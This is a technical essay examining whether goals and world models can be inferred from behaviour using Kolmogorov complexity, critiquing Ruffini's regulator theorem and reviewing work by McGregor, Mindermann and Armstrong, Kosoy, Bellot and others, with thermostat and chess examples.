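P(W,R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

The proof has four steps:

1. A short program can run W and R together and print x, so every pair that produces x is a program for x. By Bayes' rule, its posterior weight is 2^−K(W,R), up to a constant factor, divided by the total weight of all programs that print x. This total is 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor, a result called the *coding theorem*. The posterior weight is therefore about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
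2. By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. The world alone, with the signal fixed at 0, prints y. So K(W) is at least K(y), up to a constant.
4. Putting these together, the exponent is at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant. Since 2^−K(R) is at most 1, the proof drops that factor.

In Ruffini's reading, the support for the pair halves with each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap. *The Algorithmic Regulator* concludes that a regulator with a large gap very probably carries information about its world. *A Gentle Introduction to the Algorithmic Agent and Kolmogorov Theory*, a primer on Ruffini's website, goes further and concludes that an agent must contain a model. It counts the thermostat as an agent in the strict sense, with a model (cold or fine), an objective (fine is better than cold) and a rule for deciding whether to heat.

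The thermostat fits this reading poorly. If its program has 50 bits, it can't share much more than 50 bits of information with anything. That is about 930 bits short of the gap of 980, so the theorem gives the actual pair of room and thermostat a weight of at most C × 2^−930.

### One simple output proves nothing

Ruffini warns in an appendix against inferring a model from a single compressible output. Suppose a world computes something arbitrarily complicated, multiplies it by the regulator's signal, then prints the product. If the regulator sends 0, the world prints only zeros. Someone who knows this can infer that the world's program ends with a multiplication or something similar, but learns nothing about the complicated part.

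A simple output always excludes some worlds. *The Algorithmic Regulator* gives the example of a world that prints its own source code, so its output is as complex as the world itself. But if that is the only world excluded from nearly 2^1000 candidates, the description of each remaining world gets shorter by much less than a bit.

The regulator may not contain even this small amount of information. Take two independent patternless strings and combine them digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For instance, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. When the strings are long, neither one alone reveals anything about the result, but together they determine it. Similarly, the regulator and the fact that the output is simple may together reveal something about the world that the regulator alone does not. Ruffini accepts that, because of this problem, comparing the on and off outputs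 of a single episode doesn't prove that world and regulator share information, so he turns to probabilities.

### Switching the world off

The comparison handles the world that multiplies by the signal. That world also outputs all zeros when the regulator is off, so the gap is zero. A harder case, which Ruffini does not discuss, comes from reversing the signal. Suppose a world stores a patternless list of 1,000 bits. At each step, it prints the next bit of the list if the signal is 0, and prints 0 if the signal is 1. The regulator always sends 1.

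The on output is a thousand zeros and the off output is the list, so the gap is again about 980 bits. But "always send 1" is a program of perhaps five bits, which can share hardly more than five bits with any world. The program would work equally well with any other list.

A thermostat stuck on *heat* can also make the room's temperature log simpler. If constant heating pushes the temperature past the top of a scale that ends at 30°, every entry in the log is 30. This log is as simple as a log of 20s, so the stuck thermostat has the same gap as the working one. Scoring the error instead of the temperature, as Ruffini proposes, wouldn't distinguish the two, because a constant error of ten degrees is as compressible as a constant error of zero.

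The theorem still holds for the main switch and gives the pair a tiny weight. However, it would be wrong to conclude that a regulator with a model is more probable. Imagine a more careful regulator that contains a copy of the list and sends 1 only when the next bit is a 1. It also makes the world print a thousand zeros. Suppose the world takes 1,000 bits, and suppose the constant regulator shares nothing with it. Ignoring constants, the figures might be:

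| | Always sends 1 | Contains the list |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the regulator | 5 | 1,010 |
| Information shared with the world | 0 | 1,000 |
| Complexity of the pair | 1,005 | 1,010 |
| Upper bound from the theorem | 2^−980 | 2^20 |
| Posterior weight | 2^−985 | 2^−990 |

The bound of 2^20 on the careful regulator's probability excludes nothing, since no probability exceeds 1. The constant regulator is 32 times as probable as the careful one, even though it shares no information with the world.

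The last step of the proof is misleading because it drops K(R). A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) exceeds K(R) by at most a constant. If the proof kept K(R), the bound would be at most a constant times 2^−Δ, however much information the regulator shares with the world. Ruffini mentions this sharper bound but drops the term to focus on the shared information and the gap. The theorem establishes that any particular complicated world is an improbable explanation of a simple output.

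### From one pair to all pairs

Ruffini also claims that, over all pairs together, the probability that the shared information is at most Δ − k is no more than a constant times 2^−k, given the on output and the complexity of the off output. If this were true, a gap of 980 bits would make it almost certain that the regulator shares nearly 980 bits with the world.

This does not follow from the bounds on single pairs, though he presents it as a consequence of them. In a lottery with a billion tickets, each ticket has a tiny chance of winning, yet one of them wins. Bounding the total probability also requires knowing how many pairs there are.

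The worlds with a main switch are a counterexample to the claim. There are 2^1000 possible lists of 1,000 bits. Suppose that a world of this kind and its constant regulator together take 30 bits in addition to the list. Each pair then has a prior weight of about 2^−1030. At least half of the lists have a complexity of 999 bits or more, so the pairs with these lists have a total weight of at least about 2^−31. Seeing the output of a thousand zeros can only raise this figure, because all of these pairs produce that output. The probability that the regulator is merely holding down a switch is therefore at least about one in two billion, while Ruffini's claim implies that it is at most a constant times about 2^−970.

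One in two billion is still small, but it reflects only the 30 bits it takes to describe a switch. In a run of a million steps, the same calculation still gives 2^−31, while the claimed bound falls to about 2^−999,970. No constant can make up for this difference. Ruffini's claim fixes the off complexity at one exact value, but this hardly matters because most lists have a complexity within a few bits of their length.

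The appendix contains a proof of a related claim, that all programs k bits longer than the shortest program for x have a combined posterior weight of at most a constant times 2^−k. The proof bounds the number of such programs by a constant times 2^k, and each one has 2^−k times the weight of the shortest program. The product of these factors is a constant, so the proof does not show that the combined weight falls as k grows.

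The same cancellation applies to Ruffini's remark that, for fixed K(W) and K(R), each additional bit of shared information doubles a pair's weight. This is correct for a single pair, but there are generally about twice as many pairs that share one bit less, so it does not follow that most of the probability is on pairs that share a lot of information.

### Worlds that a regulator has to know

In some worlds, a large gap does require a model. Suppose the world still stores a patternless list, but now prints 0 when the next bit of the list equals the regulator's signal and 1 when they differ. With the regulator off, the world prints the list. To make the world print only zeros, the regulator has to send the list, bit by bit. It can't learn the next bit from the zeros it gets back, so its program must already contain the list.

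This argument extends to outputs that are not all zeros. Anyone with the regulator's program and the output with the regulator on can calculate every signal the regulator sent, then recover the list from the signals and the output. Given the regulator's program, the list therefore takes at most K(x) bits to describe. On its own it takes K(y) bits, so the regulator shares at least K(y) − K(x) = Δ bits with it, apart from small error terms. This bound doesn't require a prior over worlds. *The Algorithmic Regulator* calculates that, in worlds of this kind, a regulator sending random signals would lower the complexity by d bits with a probability of at most 2^(1−d).

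The argument requires that the off output can be recovered from the on output and the signals, which is impossible if the regulator can shut the world off. It also requires that the regulator receive nothing except the output whose complexity is measured. The working thermostat violates the second condition, because it senses small changes in temperature that the log in whole degrees leaves out. It heats in response to these changes, so it needs no advance copy of the weather. If the log contained everything the thermostat senses, it would probably contain traces of the weather too, and the gap would be smaller.

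### An objective and a boundary

Ruffini also derives an objective from the gap Δ. By the coding theorem, the universal prior gives the output with the regulator on about 2^Δ times the weight of the output with it off. He concludes that the regulator acts as if it were maximising the gap. This objective, the shared information as a model, and the policy as a planner are his three parts of an agent.

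He explicitly calls this a representation, not a mechanism. The regulator need not compute any complexities, and he concedes that every deterministic regulator trivially has a policy. But even the "as if" claim goes beyond the theorem, which compares only two outputs. The regulator that always sends 1 fits the description as well as any other. To show that a regulator maximises the gap, one would have to compare it with other regulators that could have been in its place.

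To look for agents in living things or in the Game of Life, Ruffini proposes trying different boundaries and picking the subsystems with the largest gap. This would make the boundary a result of the analysis instead of an assumption. But the search could easily pick out things that nobody would call agents. A thick wall keeps a room's temperature log simple, and without the wall the log would follow the weather. If removing the wall counts as switching it off, the wall has a large gap, even though it senses nothing and always does the same thing.

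## Whether behaviour alone can fix a goal

One can explain a thermostat that heats cold rooms by saying that it wants warmth and believes its heater warms the room, or that it wants cold and believes its heater cools the room. Both explanations predict the same output after every history, so no amount of observation can decide between them.

Any definition that infers a goal from a system's behaviour has to deal with this ambiguity. For any given deterministic policy, a utility function can be contrived that fits it. An obvious remedy is to require also that the goal fit no other policy, or that the whole explanation be simple. Two negative results concern these remedies.

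### Environments that single out one policy

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute goals and beliefs to a system together, using a *teleo-environment*, an environment that also signals success or no success at each step. The system does not receive this signal. Its goal is to make success happen at least once, and further successes add nothing. The teleo-environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it describes what the system supposedly believes about them.

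An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no policy has a higher probability of success in it than the system's own. This condition rules out no system, because every policy is optimal in a teleo-environment where success is certain whatever the system does. A stricter condition requires the system's policy to be the only optimal one, so that anyone who knows the teleo-environment can work out what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if the policy is deterministic.

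The working thermostat shows why every deterministic policy qualifies. Suppose the environment chooses *cold* or *warm* by a fair coin at each step and signals success with probability 3/4, as long as every output so far matches the thermostat's. After the first different output, success never occurs again. The thermostat fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)^n, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

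A copy might differ from the original only in its third output, and only if the first two readings were both *cold*. Those readings have probability 1/4, and the probability of no success in the first three steps is 1/64. The copy therefore has a 1/256 chance of never succeeding, which makes it slightly worse than the original. The same reasoning applies to any other difference, however late it comes.

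The coin tosses and the uncertain success are both necessary. If some reading could never occur, a policy could respond to it differently without doing any worse. If it were ever certain that success had already happened, the system could do anything from then on. The permanent loss of success is the same device as hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that here it is used to explain existing behaviour instead of to control an agent.

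For the other half of the theorem, suppose a thermostat heats with probability 0.7 at its first cold reading and is deterministic otherwise. It behaves like a mixture of two deterministic thermostats, one that heats at that reading and one that doesn't, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Its probability of success is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. The random thermostat may therefore be among the best policies, but it can't be the only best one.

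*Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls the theorem "in a sense" a no-go theorem. The only thing that distinguishes the uniquely optimal policies is that they aren't random, so systems that pursue goals show no other special behaviour that a test could detect. A thermostat stuck on *heat* meets that condition as well as a working one does. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether the approach of *Agents and Devices*, which assumes well-defined classes of both, can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

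This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which concerns only which attributions are consistent with a policy. Orseau and colleagues also weigh attributions by their complexity. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which attribution is better. They suspect that it is rarely if ever fruitful to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail. The theorem does show that optimality contributes nothing to the separation, which must therefore come entirely from the weights.

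McGregor and colleagues prove that requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as inputs arrive doesn't shorten the list of attributions when all policies are available. Every permissible attribution turns into another permissible one if the observer updates it by a form of Bayes' rule in which the observer also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded.

In their example, the first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to a world where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the system enters a world where it needs action B to succeed. The system can't tell which world it is in. It should choose B even though it is probably in the first world, because a second success is worth nothing. Choosing B guarantees at least one success, while choosing A gives a 0.9 probability of one.

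Theorems in economics and decision theory take a person's preferences as given and derive a utility function that is unique apart from simple changes such as a different unit. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead. Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour requires knowing its beliefs, and vice versa, so very different teleo-environments can single out the same policy.

### A driver without memory

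The theorem still holds for a limited class of policies if the class includes all the deterministic ones. If the class leaves some of these out, a random policy can be uniquely optimal. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a problem Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997.

A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to turn off at the second. The driver has no memory, so can't know how many exits have gone by and can only choose the probability p of turning at each one. The probability of continuing once and then turning is (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. A deterministic driver without memory always fails, because it either turns at the first exit or never turns. A driver with memory could succeed every time by continuing once and then turning.

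The argument about mixtures fails here because tossing a coin at every exit is different from tossing one at the start to decide what kind of driver to be. Choosing at random between the two deterministic drivers never succeeds. Choosing at random between drivers with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 succeeds with probability 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 from tossing a fair coin at every exit.

Limits on memory thus change which behaviours a goal can single out. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits might also explain why some attributions are better than others, but say they have only made a start on this. The explanation would succeed if, in some realistic class of limited policies, the uniquely optimal ones were roughly those that people already call agents.

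The driver also shows a drawback of this approach, which is that an attribution that fits at the start can stop fitting after one step. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated teleo-environment requires turning at the next one. The best policy without memory would then be to turn with certainty, but the driver still tosses a coin.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

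The thermostat's ambiguity about warmth and cold disappears if the observer knows what the system believes about its heater. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually starts from a known environment. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can then identify an agent's goal in principle. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the strong assumptions behind this result: the agent observes everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can design those environments. The only remaining ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best.

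People don't maximise reward perfectly, and Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that they do. They represent a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a function from reward functions to policies. The planner represents all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows π completely, so observing more behaviour would add no information.

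Every reward function then fits the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. Someone who wants to help but doesn't know which reward function is right can do badly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that, for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Suppose Anna heats her flat when it is cold and switches the heater off when she goes out, except on Fridays, when she forgets. Her friends would say that she wants comfort and low bills but is forgetful. Here are this explanation and four others that give exactly the same policy, with what each would mean for a helper:

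| Reward | Planner | What a helper should do on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort and low bills | Sensible, but forgetful on Fridays | Switch the heater off |
| 1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | Perfect maximiser | Leave the heater on |
| −1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | Perfect minimiser | Prevent whatever Anna does |
| 0 for everything | Acts as Anna does, whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
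| Discomfort and high bills | The first planner with the sign of every reward reversed | Leave the heater on and open the windows |

Let R_π be the reward function in the second row and p_g the planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Then p_g(R_π) = π, because R_π rewards only the actions of π. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before planning, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Reversing the reward as well restores the original policy, since (−p)(−R) = p(R). The third row follows from the second in this way, and the fifth from the first.

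### How much the wrong explanations cost

Mindermann and Armstrong show that all four alternatives are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to reject them, even though they look contrived.

Take any pair (p, R) that explains π. A program that contains the pair can apply p to R and so obtain π. A few more lines then turn π into one of the three degenerate pairs, those in the second, third and fourth rows. For the second row, one line gives a reward of 1 if an action agrees with π and 0 otherwise, and a short loop searches for the action with the highest reward. If c is the length of the longest such addition, then

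K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every pair that explains π, including the simplest, so each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. Reversing both signs also adds only a little to the description, so K(−p, −R) and K(p, R) differ by at most c. Mindermann and Armstrong call a programming language reasonable if c is small. They concede that on a contrived reference machine the friends' explanation could have the shortest description.

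The inequality still allows the simplest pair to be the intended one. Suppose the simplest pair is the friends' explanation of Anna, which takes a million bits, and each degenerate pair takes 20 bits more. The universal prior then gives the friends' explanation about a million times the weight of each degenerate pair. The argument works only if the intended pair's complexity is well above the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong state this step as an informal conjecture and give three reasons for it.

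One is that human irrationality is complicated. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full planner must specify how strong this effect is for each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair therefore determines how far a person falls short of the ideal in every situation, while in the degenerate pairs this shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step.

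They also argue that the intended pair depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices are rational in standard puzzles. The same person may even judge their own values differently when the questions come in a different order. The third reason is that people have searched for thousands of years for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without finding one.

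### Whether the intended explanation could be the simplest

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that none of these reasons supports the conjecture. If the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy π, he argued, then the shortest way to write π is to write p and R and apply one to the other. Each degenerate pair contains π, so it would be slightly longer than the intended pair, and a search for the simplest explanation would find the intended pair first.

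On this hypothesis, the intended pair can be arbitrarily complicated, since human behaviour is complicated too. It may also contain information that the policy lacks. For example, the digits of the number π contain no information about which formula someone used to calculate them, yet the shortest program that prints them may use a particular formula.

Armstrong answered that the intended pair has to produce both the policy and the full list of biases. Producing both takes more bits than producing the policy alone, unless some short calculation derives the list from the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is at issue, because on his hypothesis such a calculation exists. Armstrong accepted that it might exist, but took the failure to find it so far as evidence that it does not.

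That evidence seems weak. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and the policy is finite, a short program can find the planner and reward by brute force. It tries programs of length K(π) until one produces π, then reads the planner and reward from that program. Besides π, its only input is the number K(π), which takes about 20 bits to write if K(π) is a million. But the search would take far too long to run in practice, so it's no surprise that philosophers and economists have not found the answer this way.

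The argument from disagreement is better. Suppose people could reasonably disagree about whether each of 500 habits is a bias or a taste, independently of the others. One policy would then have 2^500 acceptable pairs, and most of them would take about 500 bits to specify even given the policy. The pair a particular judge intends would have to be exceptional to be the simplest.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) uses the example of a person who bids for milk and dark chocolate in an auction that rewards honest bids. In a simplified version, suppose the person may have a bias that swaps the two bids. A higher bid for milk chocolate then means either that the person prefers milk and has no bias, or that they prefer dark and have the bias. The bids carry one bit of information, but it takes two to specify both the taste and the bias. Favouring the simplest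 explanation would supply the second bit by assuming there is no bias, whether or not that is true.

Kokotajlo also thought the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could build degenerate pairs there too. For example, the initial conditions could be empty and the law could be that exactly the observed events happen. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has done, and any split between laws and initial conditions that does so is good enough. Someone who knows Anna's whole policy can already predict what she would do in any situation, but still doesn't know whether to switch off her heater.

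This answer seems right, and it limits the argument's scope. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws the same contrast between attributing preferences in order to satisfy them and attributing goals, as Dennett does, in order to predict behaviour. Rival explanations that predict equally well don't undermine Dennett's project, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to act on the goal. The reversed pair is especially difficult because no observation can change its odds against the intended pair. If the extra signs take ten bits, the odds stay at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended pair however much behaviour is observed, and on another machine they could favour the reversed pair.

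Finding a short program that takes a person's policy and returns a planner and reward that people accept would show that simplicity is sufficient. Proving it insufficient for a particular person is harder, because that requires a lower bound on complexity, and any proof system can prove such bounds only up to a limit. One could instead build a large class of artificial agents with known rewards and biases, and show by counting that most of them have a wrong explanation simpler than the right one. Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity is insufficient, partly because he expected the simplest account of a human mind to have many components that don't divide into a planner and a reward.

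### Definite goals for very intelligent policies

Kosoy expects the problem to be smaller for systems that are very good at what they do. Her measure of goal-directed intelligence is how much more complex a successful policy is than its goal and prior, and this difference is small or zero for all four alternative explanations of Anna. The reward for doing whatever Anna does is about as complex as her policy. If all rewards are zero, the simplest possible policy does as well as she does. If she wants discomfort and high bills, a trivial policy does better than she does.

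Kosoy's measure does this by leaving out the planner. It includes only goals that the system achieves better than simple policies could, so a perfect minimiser is never a candidate. Mindermann and Armstrong hold that inferring preferences always requires an assumption about planners or rewards that doesn't come from observation. Restricting the goals in this way is such an assumption, though it seems reasonable for a skilled system.

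This measure does not settle what Anna wants on Fridays. Suppose it takes ten bits to add "and leave the heater on on Fridays" to her goal. The shortest policy that does as well by the new goal also needs about ten more bits, so the gap between the length of the policy and the length of the goal stays about the same. In this case, the measure doesn't distinguish a bias from a taste.

Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy nevertheless has a nearly definite goal. Take any utility function u and prior ζ of finite complexity, and any small loss ε. The conjecture is that there is an intelligence level g such that, if a policy reaches at least g for both (u, ζ) and some other pair (u′, ζ′), then every policy that is optimal for the second pair loses at most ε by the standards of the first. The two goals may differ in form, but pursuing the second optimally would achieve the first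 almost as well as possible.

One reader objected that two utility functions can share an optimal policy, so the conjecture would not let anyone infer u. Kosoy replied that her aim was to produce behaviour that scores well on the unknown u, not to infer u. Ideally, this behaviour would score better than the observed system can with its limited computing power.

In the same reply, she said she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work. She gave no reason, but the statement might fail for a system that plays superb chess on some days and superb Go on the others. Winning at chess and winning at Go could each be a simple goal with a large gap. But a policy that is optimal for Go may play chess at random, and so do very badly on the chess goal.

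Comparing only the goals with the largest gaps might fix this. Suppose each skill takes 400 bits and each goal with its prior takes 150, so each gap is 250. If the skills have nothing in common, a policy with both takes about 800 bits. The goal of winning at both takes at most about 300, so its gap is at least about 500, which makes it the better attribution. Proving a version of the claim limited to the largest gaps would support Kosoy's view for very capable systems. The claim would be refuted if someone found policies of unlimited intelligence with two goals that tie for the largest gap and favour very different actions.

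### Evidence and assumptions from outside

Speaking is an action, so Anna's policy already includes her answer to every question, including what she wants. Suppose she says that she hates paying to heat an empty flat. The perfect maximiser in the table says the same words, because saying them earns a reward of 1. Her answer is evidence against the explanation on which she enjoys doing so only if one assumes that people usually tell the truth about their goals.

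Armstrong accepts that people's statements are useful once some assumption connects them to preferences. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a short assumption might be enough for a machine that already understands human concepts. One could tell the machine to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true, and this assumption can be short because the research contains most of the information.

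Looking inside the system raises a similar difficulty. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed it would not help without a function that maps brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a related point about probing the internal states of artificial agents. Such methods depend on what the states mean, and like behavioural methods they assume one can list the possible goals. Internal evidence could still distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. If Anna's brain stored a plan to switch the heater off and lost it every Friday, forgetfulness would be a much better explanation than taste. One could test this approach by training systems with known goals and defects, then checking whether a method fixed in advance identifies both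 in systems that were not used to develop it.

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods make an assumption about the planner instead. A common one is *noisy rationality*, which says that the planner is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes random mistakes. This works badly for Anna because her mistake is systematic. After fifty Fridays, an observer who expects only random mistakes will conclude that she likes to heat an empty flat.

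Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how ambiguous the reward remains under each of the most common assumptions. They also give exact conditions for how far the real planner can differ from the assumed one before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Part of the dispute then becomes an empirical question about whether people's mistakes stay within those limits, though answering it still requires an independent way to recognise a mistake.

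Knowing a system's goal, and that it maximises that goal perfectly, isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its beliefs may still be unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. It maximises the chance of a good outcome and correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on ordinary patients. Blood pressure improves in 40 per cent of patients on either treatment. The share of all patients who have both improved blood pressure and a good outcome is 20 per cent on treatment 0 and 40 per cent on treatment 1.

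Now the patients also take a second drug that improves everybody's blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond to treatment once their blood pressure has improved. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the existing data. In one, the chance of a good outcome with the second drug is 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1. In the other, it is 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. The AI could have internalised either model, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

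They prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. In this example, the chance of a good outcome with treatment 1 is at least 0.4, if it helps none of the 60 per cent, and at most 1, if it helps all of them. For treatment 0 the range is 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90 per cent of the patients already had improved pressure, each range would be only 0.1 wide, and the observer could often predict the choice.

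## Measuring the complexity of a course of action

We can also measure the complexity of what a system does without considering its goals. A game of chess seems more complex than an hour of a thermostat's switching, and information theory offers several ways to measure the difference. All of these measures depend on what we count as an action and how we write it down.

### What counts as one action

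A chess move can be a single action, three key presses for someone who types "Nh6", or thousands of signals from nerves to muscles for someone who moves a wooden knight. Other activities involve different actions. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) gives the examples of a driver, who steers, accelerates and brakes, and a programmer, who chooses among all possible programs.

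*Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation* (Catt, Hutter and Veness, 2021) puts different sets of actions into a common format by encoding them in binary. The agent chooses one bit at a time, and a decoder turns the bits into an action as soon as they identify one. The decoder uses a model that gives each action a probability p, and the action's code is about −log p bits long.

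The chess model learned from nine megabytes of grandmaster games. After the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's usual reply, the pawn move a6, takes 2 bits to encode, while moving a knight to the edge of the board with Nh6 takes 15. A sensible four-move continuation takes 10 bits in total, and a foolish one that gives away the queen takes 40. Under a code that treats all moves alike, each of 30 legal moves would take 5 bits.

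Catt and colleagues prove that this recoding doesn't change how well an agent can do, because the bit that completes a move has the same expected reward as the move. But the code affects what counts as acting at random. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each bit plays a6 about a quarter of the time and Nh6 about once in 33,000 games, so it plays roughly as the model predicts a grandmaster would. An agent that picks uniformly at random from the 30 legal moves plays both equally often.

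Translating a finished record from one code to another changes its Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, since a fixed program can do the translation. Recording in finer detail can add far more. A record of forty chess moves at 5 bits each takes 200 bits. If it also includes a thousand muscle signals per move, each with one bit of random tremor, it grows by 40,000 bits that are unrelated to chess. Someone who studies tremor would want those bits, so the right level of detail depends on what the record is meant to explain.

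### Four measures on one example

Suppose a thermostat receives 1,000 readings, half of them cold, in no pattern. Somebody sets the readings by hand, so the thermostat's outputs don't affect them. The simplest measure of what the thermostat does is the number of actions available to it. There are two, so each output can carry at most one bit. This limit is the same for every thermostat, whether it works or not.

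The entropy of the outputs also takes into account how often the system uses each action. If P(a) is the share of outputs that are a, the entropy is

H(A) = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

It is one bit if the thermostat heats half the time and zero if it always heats. The *mutual information* between situation and action measures how much the situation reveals about the action:

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) π(a | s) log [ π(a | s) / P(a) ]

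Here s is the situation, in this case the latest reading, and the sum runs over all pairs of situation and action. Some psychologists call this quantity *policy complexity*. Finally, there is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole string of outputs, either alone or with the readings as free input. These are the approximate values for six thermostats, in bits:

| Thermostat | Entropy per output | Mutual information per output | K of outputs | K given the readings |
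|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | a few dozen |
| Right nine times in ten | 1 | 0.53 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Working, but one reading late | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | a few dozen |
| Alternates, whatever the reading | 1 | 0 | a few dozen | a few dozen |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stuck on *heat* | 0 | 0 | a few dozen | a few dozen |

Entropy is the same for the first five, because it ignores both the order of the outputs and their relation to the readings. K depends on the order, so it separates the alternating thermostat from the coin tosser, but it gives the coin tosser and the working thermostat the same value. Only the last column separates those two without requiring us to choose in advance which readings matter. Mutual information requires that choice, so the late thermostat scores zero when we take the latest reading as the situation, but would score one bit if we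 took the reading before it.

The name "policy complexity" is also misleading here. Mutual information depends on how often each situation arises. In a house where 99 per cent of readings are cold, the working thermostat's value falls from 1 bit to 0.08, though its policy hasn't changed. The value also can't exceed one bit for a system with two outputs, even if the system is a thermostat that needs a patternless table of 1,024 bits to look up its output from the last ten readings.

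Mutual information measures how closely the actions have to track the situation, which matters when attention or memory is scarce. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) builds a theory of decisions on a conversion rate between utility and information. To illustrate such a trade, suppose each correct output is worth 1. The thermostat that is right nine times in ten then loses an average of 0.1 per step but uses 0.47 fewer bits than one that is always right, so it is the better choice if saving a bit is worth more than about 0.21.

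The last column also needs care if the outputs affect the readings, because later readings may then reveal even the coin tosser's outputs. Describing each output using only the readings that came before it avoids this.

### Simon's ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its path winds and doubles back, and a drawing of it would be hard to describe. Simon argued that the ant is simple. It heads for home and goes around whatever is in its way, so its path winds because of the obstacles on the beach.

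Suppose there are 500 pebbles in the ant's way, and it passes each one on the side where the ground is lower. If the slopes follow no pattern, it takes about 500 bits to describe the path. The ant's rule might take 50, and anyone who has the rule and a map of the beach can work out the path. On a sheet of glass the same ant would walk in a straight line. For a deterministic policy π, the general relation is

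K(outputs | inputs) ≤ K(π) + c

because the policy and the inputs together determine the outputs. A complex string of outputs is therefore evidence of a complex policy only to the extent that the inputs don't account for it. The inequality fails for random policies, since the coin tosser has a very short program and 1,000 unexplained bits.

A complex policy can also produce a simple string, because a short run reveals only a few of its outputs.

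Simon thought that people are fairly simple, and that most of the apparent complexity of their behaviour comes from their surroundings. He counted the contents of a person's memory among those surroundings. This makes the claim easier to defend, but how much of the complexity is attributed to the person then depends on where one draws the boundary between the person and the surroundings.

### Estimating K from a record

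Since no program computes K, researchers usually estimate it with an ordinary file compressor, which gives an upper bound.

Compressors use repeated pieces and differences in how often symbols occur, but no other kind of regularity. For example, a text file with a million digits of π takes up a million bytes. A compressor can reduce it to about 415,000 bytes because the file contains only ten different symbols, but it can hardly reduce it further, even though a short program can print all the digits.

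Compressors fail to measure the complexity of short strings because the compressed file has a fixed overhead. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, compressed fifteen strings of two to six symbols. One compressor produced files of 64 or 72 bytes and another produced files of 37 to 39 bytes, whether or not the string had a pattern.

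They prefer the *coding theorem method*, which Zenil helped to develop. It relies on the coding theorem, which states that a string of complexity K has weight 2^−K under the universal prior, up to a constant factor. The method runs an enormous number of very small Turing machines on blank tapes and counts how often they output each string. If a string accounts for one in 256 of the outputs, its estimated complexity is 8 bits.

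This makes it possible to compare strings of ten symbols, but only relative to the chosen collection of machines. The constant in the theorem could easily be larger than the estimates, which ranged from 3 to 8 for the fifteen strings. Zenil and colleagues reply that the estimates stay fairly stable when one samples other small machines or uses a different model of computation. This suggests that the choice among small machines of the usual kinds matters little, but it can't establish that those kinds are the right ones.

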